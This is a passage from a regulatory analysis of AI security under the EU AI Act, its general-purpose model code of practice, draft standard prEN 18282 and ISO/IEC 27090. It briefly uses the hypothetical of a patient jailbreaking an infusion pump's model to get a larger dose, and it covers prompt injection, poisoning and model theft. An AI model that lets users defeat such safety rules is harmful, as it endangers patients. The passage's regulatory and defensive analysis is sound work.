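Article 15 of the EU AI Act again separates accident from attack. Paragraph 4, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people, and suggests redundancy, such as backup plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows no new wording in either paragraph.

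A patient who jailbreaks the pump's model to get a larger dose fits neither paragraph well, because the request isn't an error and the patient is an authorised user. Arguably, though, nobody authorised the patient to defeat the dose rules, and paragraph 5 does list inputs designed to make a model go wrong. The wording supports either reading, so the maker would be wise to deal with this patient under Article 9. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

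The Act is stricter about repairs than Clymer and colleagues, who allow a month. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the rules must "immediately" take the necessary corrective action, which can mean disabling or recalling it. The month is meant to end before the risk passes the threshold, so the two can be compatible, but only if the developer notices the problem early.

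### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". It has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement of the Act's applicable rules began a year later. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires these providers to conduct adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

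Jailbreaks mostly fall under the first two duties and theft under the last. Article 55 doesn't require a provider to show how these duties depend on each other. A provider could pass its adversarial tests, but that would offer little protection if somebody copied the model and ran it without safeguards. The definition of systemic risk does combine these concerns, because it includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety and public security, whatever the cause.

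Providers of general-purpose models may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The code covers safety and security in a single chapter. According to the European Parliament, the European Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only a harmonised standard gives a provider the legal presumption that it complies. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

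### The new security standards

*prEN 18282*, a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is meant to help providers of high-risk systems meet Article 15(5). The bodies sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish it on 12 January 2027. As of October 2026, the only published harmonised standard for the Act covered quality management.

The draft links security to safety better than its narrow purpose might suggest. Providers are supposed to identify AI-specific threats and vulnerabilities and consider them in the system's overall risk process, not in a separate risk management system. The draft also has clauses on what testers should assume attackers know, which events trigger new tests, and the criteria for accepting results. These clauses could supply the security evidence in a joint assurance case.

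It leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, however, so a provider would still have to connect protecting the model with protecting the computers that run it. It also defines cybersecurity by reference to "malicious third parties", which again fits the pump's patient badly. It defines direct prompt injection more broadly, as an attacker giving a system instructions that make it behave contrary to its intended use. That definition would include many jailbreaks, and it covers the patient if "attacker" includes a user who means no harm to anybody else.

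ISO/IEC (2026) published the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October. It describes the consequences of security threats specific to AI and how to detect and reduce them. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can apply it.

IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary on the standard, lists poisoned training data, stolen models and prompt injection among the threats the standard covers. It notes that the standard largely disregards accidents such as design flaws and bugs. The standard addresses attacks on AI that concern the system's owner, not the use of AI to harm others. A provider could therefore use it to protect a chatbot from theft, but would get little help from it with a user who asks the chatbot how to write malware. Article 55 would still require the provider to reduce the risk of such misuse if the article covered the model and the risk was systemic.
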